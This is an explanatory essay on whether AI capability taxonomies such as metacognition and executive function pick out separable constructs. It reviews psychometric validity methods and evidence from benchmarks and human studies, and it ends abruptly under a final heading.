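# Testing whether AI capability taxonomies pick out real and separable constructs

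## What do AI capability taxonomies claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's performance on them. The score is often the share of answers the system gets right. Some benchmarks are named after their contents, such as school mathematics or medical exam questions. Others are named after a mental ability, such as reasoning, memory, metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking) or executive function (the control of thought and action in pursuit of a goal). Several research groups have divided what an AI system can do into lists of such abilities. A list like this is called a capability taxonomy, and each ability on it is called a faculty.

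The capability names come mostly from human psychology, where they refer to constructs. A construct is an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from test scores. For example, a psychologist might infer a person's reasoning ability from a score of 17 out of 20 on a set of puzzles. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

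In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to show how a score can depend on more than the construct it is meant to measure. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct number. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models have done much worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that claiming it measures "logical reasoning" needs more argument.

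A label such as "executive function" on a benchmark is a hypothesis, and data can count against it in two ways. If the label is right, a model that does well on one test of executive function should tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Those tests should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other faculties, which is called discriminant validity. A category can easily pass the first check and fail the second. If newer models are simply better at everything, any five tests chosen at random will agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't support any label given to them.

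### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a taxonomy for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can match people across the range of cognitive tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception: taking in and processing sensory information
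- generation: producing text, speech, movements or computer actions
- attention: focusing on some information at the expense of the rest
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing information and retrieving it later
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition
- executive functions

Two more, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties. The authors drew the list from research on people, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The list covers what a system can accomplish but doesn't specify how.

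Their scheme divides metacognition into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own abilities and limits, its learning processes, the contents of its memory and its behavioural tendencies. Monitoring includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, judging how well the system has learned new material, noticing errors and identifying where information came from. Control means using this knowledge and monitoring to adjust what the system does, by correcting an error or choosing a better way to learn.

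Executive functions are higher-order abilities that regulate thought and action toward a goal, and the appendix lists six:

- goal setting and maintenance
- planning, the forming of a sequence of future actions
- inhibitory control, or holding back a habitual response when the goal calls for a different one
- cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking
- conflict resolution, which means choosing among contradictory information, goals or responses
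- working memory, the manipulation of information in the mind, as when someone keeps track of intermediate results in a long sum

The evaluation protocol has three stages. Evaluators first run the system on a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty, and the suite should vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should stay private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should audit them. Next, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's "cognitive profile".

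This last stage depends heavily on the categories. To place a system on the human scale for executive functions, evaluators must merge its results for planning, inhibition, working memory and the rest into one number. Burnell and colleagues mention a simple aggregate and a more elaborate statistical model as options. Suppose one system scores 95 on planning and 45 on inhibition, and another scores 70 on both. A simple average gives each system 70. If planning and inhibition rise and fall together across systems, such cases will be rare and the average is a fair summary. If they don't, the profile won't show the difference that an evaluator would most want to see.

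Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and "hypothesize" that its ten faculties capture the key capabilities a highly general system needs. Under this hypothesis about coverage, a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The paper offers no data on whether the ten faculties are separable in the scores of AI systems, and its three example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also name construct validity as one of three main sources of uncertainty in any faculty score, along with the quality of the tasks and the randomness of model outputs. They leave propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, to separate evaluation.

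### Where the faculties overlap

Burnell and colleagues write that the basic faculties interact, overlap and build on one another, and they give examples in their appendix. They place selective attention under attention but note that researchers often consider it an executive function, and they say much the same about metacognitive control. They add that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, which they place under memory. They group working memory with the executive functions rather than with memory because it draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

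They have the most trouble with learning and memory, which they accept evaluators may struggle to separate. They suggest telling the two apart by the kind of failure. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a new one has failed at learning, while one that took the fact in and later lost it has failed at memory.

These concessions matter for anyone who builds a test. For example, a task in which a model has to notice that its approach is failing and switch to another could go under metacognition, as error monitoring and correction, or under executive functions, as cognitive flexibility. The definitions permit both, so the benchmark's designer chooses the label, and only data from models could show whether the choice makes a difference.

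### Two other ways to divide the same ground

Five months before the DeepMind paper, a large group led by the Center for AI Safety published a rival list in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, which has a general intelligence factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025). Psychologists developed the model mainly through factor analysis, which infers unobserved variables from the correlations among test scores. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues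 dropped six physical or sensory ones and built their ten components from the rest.

Each component is worth 10 percent of an overall AGI score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 in working memory, and 0 in long-term memory storage.

This taxonomy has the strongest statistical basis of the three, but the statistics come from studies of people. Language models differ in size, training data and computing power, and those differences may not produce the same categories of ability. The paper's scores can't show whether they do, because they cover only two models. With two models, any two components on which the scores differ correlate perfectly, whatever they measure.

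Hendrycks and colleagues call their ten abilities deeply interdependent and their equal weights one choice among many, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Their scoring illustrates the overlap between abilities. GPT-5 handles long inputs much better than GPT-4, but the improvement appears under reading comprehension rather than working memory for text, where both models got full marks. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, as when developers use a very long input window to make up for a model's inability to store new memories.

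Fang, Wo and colleagues (July 2026) propose a third, finer-grained taxonomy of 14 domains and 91 subskills in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. They started from textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and ten research assistants then searched fifty years of literature to refine the definitions. The domains fall into three layers, from primitive to integrative, according to how early an ability develops in people and which other abilities it seems to build on.

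There is no domain for executive function. Its usual parts are scattered, as the table shows.

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Executive functions | A component of its own | Memory |
| Planning | Executive functions | On-the-spot reasoning | Planning and decision-making |
| Cognitive flexibility | Executive functions | On-the-spot reasoning (a card-sorting test) | Creativity and innovation |
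| Theory of mind (inferring what others think) | Social cognition | On-the-spot reasoning | A domain of its own |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Metacognition | No component; avoiding hallucinations, under memory retrieval, comes closest | Metacognition |

Fang and colleagues applied their categories to 15,934 research papers. Three language models labelled the papers by the abilities they studied, and a fourth settled the harder disagreements. Theory of mind was a direct target of 114 papers and social reasoning of 281. Both were direct targets of 62 papers, compared with about two expected by chance. This overlap shows that researchers study the two abilities together, but it isn't evidence about whether models that are good at one are good at the other. Fang and colleagues themselves describe their domains and layers as hypotheses, not established properties of language models.

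None of the three groups derived its categories from AI systems' scores or checked them against such scores. The disagreements in the table are hard to resolve by argument because each placement has reasonable support in research on humans.

### What an executive-function benchmark looks like

Google followed its framework with a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited entrants to build benchmarks for the five faculties where they saw the largest gap in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition accepted entries from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and offered $200,000 in prizes.

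In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one of the two designers of Turn Bench describes the benchmark, which won a prize on the hackathon's executive-functions track. It has two sets of simple turn-based games. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the target changes partway through. In the battle games, a pared-down version of Pokémon, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and in some versions the rules reverse mid-game. Five human testers found the games trivial, while some leading models struggled.

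In one farm game, a small Claude model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building because it had to finish what it had started. This looks much like poor cognitive flexibility. Other models made basic reasoning errors at the outset. A low score on Turn Bench can therefore come from weak reasoning or weak executive control, and the total score does not distinguish between them.

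More generally, the designer questions whether it makes sense to credit language models with cognitive abilities at all, and whether scores transfer to real work. The designer also notes that a score depends on how well the prompt draws out a model's best effort, so no single prompt measures capability reliably. The designer thinks a good evaluation should either closely match the setting in which people will use the model or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and writes, "Unfortunately, Turn Bench achieves neither."

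*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on the same track, the Optimizer Benchmark, in which models schedule staff shifts. Sharing a competition track is not evidence that shift scheduling and monster battles draw on a common ability, though they may well do so.

### How benchmark authors support their labels

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that many peer-reviewed benchmarks do no better than hackathon entries. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, narrowed these to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts code them for how they defined, sampled, scored and justified what they measured.

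Of the articles, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4 percent) gave some evidence of construct validity, though by a lenient standard under which using realistic tasks was enough. Reviewers agreed only moderately on a double-checked sample (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the coding involved a fair amount of judgment. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings are limited evidence about the evaluations AI developers run on their own models.

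The most relevant figure for whether abilities are separate is the 35.2 percent of articles that compared their benchmark with others meant to measure something similar. Such a comparison can help show that tests of one ability agree. Showing that the ability is distinct also requires comparing the benchmark with tests of something else and finding less agreement.

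## How can data show that two tests measure two different things?

Psychologists developed the main methods for answering this question in the 1950s, for tests of personality and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered the common case in which no adequate measure exists to check a test against. An examiner can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but there is no direct measurement of anxiety for checking an anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging such a test by whether its correlations with other measurements fit a theory of the construct. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.

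Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Its scores also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while their correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible. Either explanation could account for the sweating, but the negligible correlations make ambition hard to defend.

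Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs its "nomological network". The network gives the construct its meaning, so a sparse network leaves that meaning vague. Defining a construct this way also makes a failed prediction ambiguous. If two tests meant to measure one construct do not correlate, either test may be faulty, or there may be no single construct to measure.

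Cronbach and Meehl preferred to ask how much of a score reflects the construct, rather than whether a test "is valid". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation then has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36 percent. On these estimates, the true share lies between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range.

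Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. For example, one "metacognition" benchmark might ask models how confident they are and another might require them to abandon a failing strategy, with scores on the two only weakly related. The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ. Benchmarks for error monitoring and cognitive flexibility could lead to this mistake if the same models do well on both for the same reason.

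### Crossing traits with methods

Correlations can also mislead because test scores depend on format as well as subject. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit". The trait is the construct, and the method is everything about the procedure that is not specific to the trait, such as the question format or the person giving the ratings. Two tests can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method.

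They illustrated the problem with data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's personalities. When classmates rated one another, courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. When a word-association test measured the same traits, its scores correlated with the classmates' ratings at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Different traits measured in the same format correlated far more strongly than the same trait measured in different formats. The 0.74 probably reflects how children rate each other more than it reflects courtesy or honesty.

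To tell the two sources of agreement apart, researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods, with every trait measured by every method. They can then arrange all the correlations in a matrix and apply four criteria:

- Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
- Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method.
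- They should also be higher than the correlations between tests of different traits that share a method.
- The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods produced the scores.

All the criteria except the convergent one concern discriminant validity. The table applies the criteria to an invented set of language models tested on metacognition and executive function, each measured by a multiple-choice test and an interactive game. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the share of the variation in each score that is not measurement error.

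| | Metacognition, multiple choice | Executive function, multiple choice | Metacognition, game | Executive function, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Executive function, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Metacognition, game | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| Executive function, game | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The two metacognition tests correlate 0.50, as do the two executive-function tests, so the tests of each faculty converge. But each metacognition test correlates 0.70 with the executive-function test in the same format. A model's score on the multiple-choice executive-function test therefore predicts its multiple-choice metacognition score better than its score on the metacognition game does. The tests lack discriminant validity because format affects scores more than the faculty being tested does.

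Tests that share neither faculty nor format correlate at 0.45. Sharing a faculty adds only 0.05, while sharing a format adds 0.25. If each score is a sum of independent parts with the same weights in every test, then 45 percent of the variation in a metacognition score is common to all four tests, 25 percent comes from the format, 5 percent is specific to metacognition, 10 percent is specific to the single test, and 15 percent is error.

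Format effects of this kind don't always rule out a construct. If the correlations of 0.45 had been 0.35, by the same arithmetic metacognition would account for 15 percent of the variation and format for 35 percent. The tests would still fail the comparison with tests in the same format, but they would clearly be detecting something specific to metacognition. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this comparison was probably typical of research on individual differences. They considered comparisons between tests in different formats the most generally relevant, and thought that in practice researchers could hope at most for evidence of variation specific to a trait, beyond the variation due to shared methods.

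An evaluator who had run only this study's two metacognition tests would have reported moderate agreement between independent measures, and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Campbell and Fiske complained that most of the evidence published in their day was incomplete in this way.

A classic example of a failed construct is social intelligence, as measured by a test from George Washington University. Three parts of the test covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. These parts correlated no more strongly with one another (0.30, 0.23 and 0.31) than with differently formatted parts of a mental alertness test (0.33 on average).

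The criterion about patterns needs at least three traits, because two traits give only one correlation per method, which is not a pattern. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a modern restatement of the guidelines, describes a simple index for this criterion. Researchers list the correlations among the traits within each method and then correlate the lists. A value near 1 means that the traits relate to each other in the same way whatever the method.

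Published AI benchmarks don't fill such a matrix. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that benchmark designers did not vary format and concept systematically, and often described the concept only loosely. Few benchmarks, if any, also have the established validity needed to serve as a standard. A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may mean that one of them is bad, or that they rest on different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning. Desai and colleagues therefore compare the average correlations among benchmarks with the same label with those among benchmarks with different labels.

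### Allowing for measurement error

Random error in either test pulls a correlation towards zero. Two tests of exactly the same ability will correlate well below 1 if both are noisy, and a careless reader could take the gap as evidence of two abilities. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75:

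0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77

The observed scores share 36 percent of their variation, but the estimate for the underlying abilities is 60 percent. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, define discriminant validity by the correlation after correcting for measurement error. Without that correction, two constructs would appear more distinct the less reliable their tests were.

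The correction depends on good estimates of reliability. If the observed correlation in this example were 0.80, the formula would give an impossible value of 1.03, which would suggest that at least one reliability had been underestimated or that sampling error had inflated the correlation. With language models, an evaluator can estimate reliability by running the same questions again, but this captures only the randomness in a model's answers. It treats the quirks of those particular questions as part of the ability, so the estimated reliability is usually too high and the correction too small.

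Marsh and colleagues account for measurement error within the matrix itself. They measure each combination of trait and setting with several questions, estimate the correlations among the error-free variables behind the answers, and test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons for statistical significance. More complex statistical models that give every trait and every method its own factor often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to suit them. Marsh and colleagues demonstrate their approach on data from 18,047 students, but studies of language models rarely have close to that many independent test-takers.

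### Removing general ability

Two tests may also correlate because both depend on something broader. Suppose that two metacognition tests correlate 0.70, which looks like good convergence, but that they correlate 0.85 and 0.80 with a measure of general ability. If general ability were the only thing connecting them, they should correlate 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The partial correlation rescales the small excess by the variation that general ability leaves unexplained in each test:

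(0.70 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.06

Only 0.06 remains, so the 0.70 is no evidence for a separate metacognitive ability. But this estimate is imprecise, because with 30 independent models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.42. That range is compatible with either no specific ability or a fairly substantial one.

If the measure of general ability includes the metacognition tests themselves, controlling for it also removes some metacognition. If the measure is noisy, some general ability remains after controlling for it and can be mistaken for a specific faculty.

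In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored language models on six proposed dimensions of reasoning: correctness, consistency across repeated attempts, robustness to rewording, local logical coherence, efficiency, and stability of the reasoning text. Robustness and efficiency had a correlation of 0.566, which fell to −0.029 after the researchers controlled for correctness. This is partly due to how the scores are defined, since any two scores with a common component tend to correlate. The robustness score counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and the efficiency formula includes correctness as a term.

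### Latent factors

Partial correlation removes a general score that a researcher has chosen in advance. Factor analysis instead estimates unobserved variables from the correlations among all the tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores, and f is a shorter list of that test-taker's levels on the latent factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the remainder, made up of measurement error and anything specific to one test. Principal component analysis, a related technique common in machine learning, has no term for the remainder, so its components mix ability with error and the peculiarities of individual benchmarks.

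If scores are standardized and two tests depend on a single factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If they depend on different factors that correlate 0.9, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Telling 0.56 from 0.50 takes a lot of data, so distinct but closely related faculties are hard to separate.

In exploratory factor analysis, the software estimates every loading and the researchers name the factors afterwards. In confirmatory analysis, the researchers first set some loadings to zero. For example, they might specify that planning tests have no loading on a metacognition factor. They then check how much better a statistical model with separate factors for metacognition and executive function fits the data than one that merges them. Extra factors always improve the fit a little, so the improvement has to be large enough to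 justify the added complexity. Even when it is, the factors may be just a convenient frame of reference. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this possibility and warned that anyone who treats factors as "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof.

An exploratory analysis needs a rule for how many factors to keep, and a common one is Horn's parallel analysis. It uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive dimension accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation in a single test. The researcher calculates eigenvalues for the real scores and for many sets of random numbers with the same number of tests and test-takers, then keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger in the real scores than in the random data. Kearns applied this method to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language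 problems. The largest eigenvalue was 11.70 out of a possible 19, and the results supported keeping five factors.

The five factors differed greatly in importance. In Kearns's standard factor model, the largest accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the factors explained, the next for 16 percent, and the other three together for 12 percent. With thousands of cases, even a minor dimension can pass the random threshold, because the largest eigenvalue from random scores would be about 1.1. With 30 models, that eigenvalue would be roughly 3, and a real but modest faculty would probably go unnoticed.

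A bifactor model separates a dominant general factor from the factors specific to each faculty. Every test loads on the general factor and on one group factor for its faculty. The group factors are independent of the general factor and of each other, so each represents only what tests of the same faculty share beyond the general factor. If three metacognition tests and three executive-function tests each load 0.8 on the general factor and 0.3 on their own group factor, tests of the same faculty should correlate 0.73 (0.8² + 0.3²) and tests of different faculties 0.64 (0.8²).

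These six tests meet the basic requirement for discriminant validity, because tests with the same label correlate more strongly than tests with different labels. But if an evaluator adds up the three metacognition tests, 78 percent of the variation in the total score comes from the general factor, 11 percent from metacognition and 11 percent from error. Although the total's reliability of 0.89 looks excellent, it mostly measures general ability.

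Omega hierarchical expresses this as one number, the share of variation in a total score that comes from the general factor. It equals the square of the summed general loadings divided by the variance of the total score. For all six tests together, that is 4.8² / 26.28, or about 0.88. A corresponding figure for each group of tests gives the specific share, here the 11 percent for metacognition. These figures depend on the bifactor model being correct, and bifactor models are flexible enough to fit many datasets that a different structure produced.

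### Evidence from single questions

All the methods so far start from total scores. Item response theory starts from individual questions, or items, and relates the probability of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest form, the one-parameter logistic model, the probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 percent chance. More elaborate versions let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, and add a minimum probability for lucky guesses, such as 0.25 for four options.

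The theory lets us test whether two benchmarks measure two abilities by checking whether two abilities predict the scores better than one. Suppose one language model correctly answers 90 percent of a set of planning questions and 50 percent of an equally difficult set of confidence questions, and another model does the reverse. If we assume a single ability, the two models must be equal, and the best prediction is 70 percent for both models on both sets. If we assume separate abilities for planning and confidence, we can predict all four scores correctly. A second ability would add nothing if every model did equally well on both sets.

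Desai and colleagues ran this comparison on pairs of benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. They hid 20 percent of the answers, fitted the one-ability and two-ability versions to the rest, and used AUC to measure how well each predicted the hidden answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They repeated this ten times with different hidden answers and recorded the average gain in AUC from adding the second ability. Because AUC is calculated on answers that weren't used for fitting, the two-ability version's extra flexibility does not guarantee it a higher score.

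A near-zero gain from using separate abilities suggests that one ability is enough, but a positive gain has more than one possible cause. The one-parameter model assumes that all items separate strong from weak AI models equally sharply. If one benchmark's items do so more sharply than the other's, separate abilities can improve the predictions even when the two benchmarks rank the AI models identically. A single ability also cannot represent two benchmarks if AI models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, so Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of benchmarks that had a strong negative correlation with capability. They add that many benchmarks may not each measure a single ability. They treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

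### When the test-takers are language models

Psychologists developed these methods for large samples of separate people. Samples of language models differ from these in several ways, some of which can reverse a conclusion.

Few distinct language models are available to analyze. Kearns describes a 2023 factor analysis, led by Ryan Burnell, that covered 29 language models. Its three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit where 0.90 counts as acceptable, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Kearns's own sample has 4,395 models, but public leaderboards contain many lightly modified copies of the same systems. An earlier study of the same leaderboard began with 3,862 models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones.

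Models in one family share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. As an extreme example, suppose a dataset of 30 models contains only six distinct models, each listed five times. A correlation of 0.50 among 30 independent cases has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. With six cases, the interval is −0.52 to 0.93, and the repeated rows add no information that would narrow it.

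The usual remedy is to resample by family. Researchers draw whole families at random, with replacement, until they have as many families as they started with. They recalculate the correlation, repeat this thousands of times, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. If a finding depends on one family, it will weaken or disappear whenever the draw leaves that family out. Desai and colleagues used this method for their correlations among 53 models from 31 families.

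The intervals then depend heavily on what counts as a family. Desai and colleagues treated Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 as four separate families. Grouping their models by developer would leave only 15 clusters and probably widen the intervals. For the comparison of one ability with two, they resampled questions instead of families. Those intervals are very narrow, but they measure how much the result might change with other questions, not with other models.

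Developers also choose which models to release. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Kearns also notes that models differ in size, which affects nearly every score and has no human equivalent. Selective release can raise or lower the correlations between scores. If a company released a model only when its combined score for coding and writing passed a threshold, any released model that was weak at coding would have to be strong at writing. The two abilities would then look less related than they are, or even negatively related.

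The range of models in a study has a similar effect. Suppose two tests correlate 0.70 across models of every level. If a researcher keeps only a group of models whose scores on one test are half as spread out, the expected correlation falls to about 0.44. A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest therefore tends to support a single general ability, while a sample of similar leading models is more compatible with separate abilities. Either sample can be valid, depending on which range of models the researcher wants to describe.

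Ceiling scores are especially misleading for discriminant validity. If nearly every model scores close to 100 percent on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise. The test will then correlate only weakly with other tests, so it could seem to measure something distinct. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

They dropped another four because of answer formats. On one of these, bAbI, the models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. Scores like these reflect the instructions more than the models' ability to work out a route.

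The study by Şenol and colleagues illustrates the problem of counting repeated observations as new cases. They tested seven models on four sets of questions and calculated correlations across the 28 combinations, each pairing a model with a question set. Logical coherence correlated −0.083 with correctness, and they concluded that it was the most distinct of their six dimensions. They do say that the 28 observations are not fully independent and call the evidence indicative.

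The confidence intervals are too narrow, and the 28 observations also mix differences between question sets with differences between models. Coherence scores averaged about 0.73 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 0.89 on a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. In the overall scores that Şenol and colleagues publish for the seven models, the correlation between coherence and correctness is about −0.51, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.40. Seven models are too few to tell whether the more accurate ones were less coherent or whether there is no relationship.

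The other end of their results shows how much a scoring rule can affect correlations. At first they counted a model as consistent only if it repeated its whole response word for word. They later extracted and compared only the final answers, using the same procedure they used to score correctness. This was sensible, because a model that rephrases the same answer is not being inconsistent. But the change substantially raised the correlations among correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency, even though the models' answers had not become any more alike. Consistency now correlated 0.928 with correctness.

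## Are metacognition and executive function separate abilities in people?

Evidence from people only partly supports the labels "metacognition" and "executive function." Executive function looks like a loose family of related abilities, and researchers often fail to find inhibition, one of its best-known members. People's metacognitive ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones carries over between tasks to some extent, but estimates of how much range from almost nothing to a great deal.

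### Three executive functions

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, gave 137 college students nine short tasks, three each for shifting, updating and inhibition. Shifting is also called cognitive flexibility, and in one test of it people alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3 from the next. Updating is replacing old items in working memory with new ones, as when someone keeps track of the last four letters in a long series. Inhibition is holding back a habitual response. One test of it was the Stroop task, in which people see the word "blue" printed in red and have to name the ink colour.

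No two tasks correlated above 0.34. But the tasks were noisy, and each drew on skills unrelated to control, such as reading or telling colours apart. Two of the updating tasks had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.42. Even if they measured exactly the same ability, their expected correlation would be √(0.31 × 0.42), or about 0.36.

Miyake and colleagues therefore used confirmatory factor analysis to estimate what the three tasks for each function had in common. The resulting factors correlated 0.42 for shifting and inhibition, 0.56 for updating and shifting, and 0.63 for updating and inhibition. A model with one factor and a model with three uncorrelated factors both fitted significantly worse. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the functions are related but clearly separable.

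That conclusion became the standard account, although some of the evidence for it was weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96. Merging those two factors worsened the fit by 4.00, just above the 3.84 threshold for statistical significance.

Some of the students' results on five more complex tests cast doubt on the tests' usual labels. Psychologists often describe the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs, as a test of planning, but in this study the inhibition factor predicted performance on it. About a quarter of the moves in the best solutions take a disk away from its final position, yet 55 percent of the students' first mistakes came when such a move was needed. They seem to have had trouble resisting the move that looked right. The students chose their own strategies, so instructions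 to plan ahead might have changed the result.

### The missing inhibition factor

In Friedman and Miyake's later revision of the model, every task loads on a general executive factor, and updating and shifting each have their own factor as well. Inhibition has no separate factor, because the general factor accounted for everything the inhibition tasks shared. Some researchers take this to mean that the general factor is inhibition, but Friedman and Miyake see it as the ability to keep a goal in mind, which inhibition tasks require more than most.

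Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in a review also titled *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, collected factor analyses of 46 samples totalling 9,756 people. For 21 of the samples, they simulated 5,000 new datasets from the published correlations and fitted seven competing models to them. The revised model did best among adults, but it produced a usable solution with acceptable fit only 41 to 42 percent of the time. A single factor did best among children and adolescents, at 32 to 36 percent. Nearly all the original papers had reported a model that fitted well, so Karr and colleagues suspect that journals favoured good fits from samples too small to support them.

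In a recent replication, the choice of model depended heavily on the criterion. In *Miyake Revisited*, Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) tested 247 students on nine tasks, seven of them adapted from the original study. They prefer the model with three correlated factors. But a single-factor model scores slightly better on two standard indices that penalise complexity, and the three-factor model improves the fit by only 5.43, less than the 7.81 required by the test that Miyake and colleagues used. The revised model fitted best on most measures but gave one task an impossible loading of 14.72.

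The correlations among the three inhibition tasks in this study ranged from 0.07 to 0.13. The Stroop task correlated more strongly with a shifting task (0.17) than with either of the other inhibition tasks. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the inhibition tasks show almost no convergent validity, let alone discriminant validity.

Other groups have found similar results. *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* (Rosales, Wong and Looney, 2023) pooled ten studies with 2,478 people and estimated that the inhibition factor explained 30 percent of the variation in its tasks, compared with 64 percent for updating and 72 percent for shifting. In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* (2021), only four of six inhibition tasks loaded on a factor, even after the researchers adjusted for people who trade accuracy for speed.

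### Why strong effects rank people poorly

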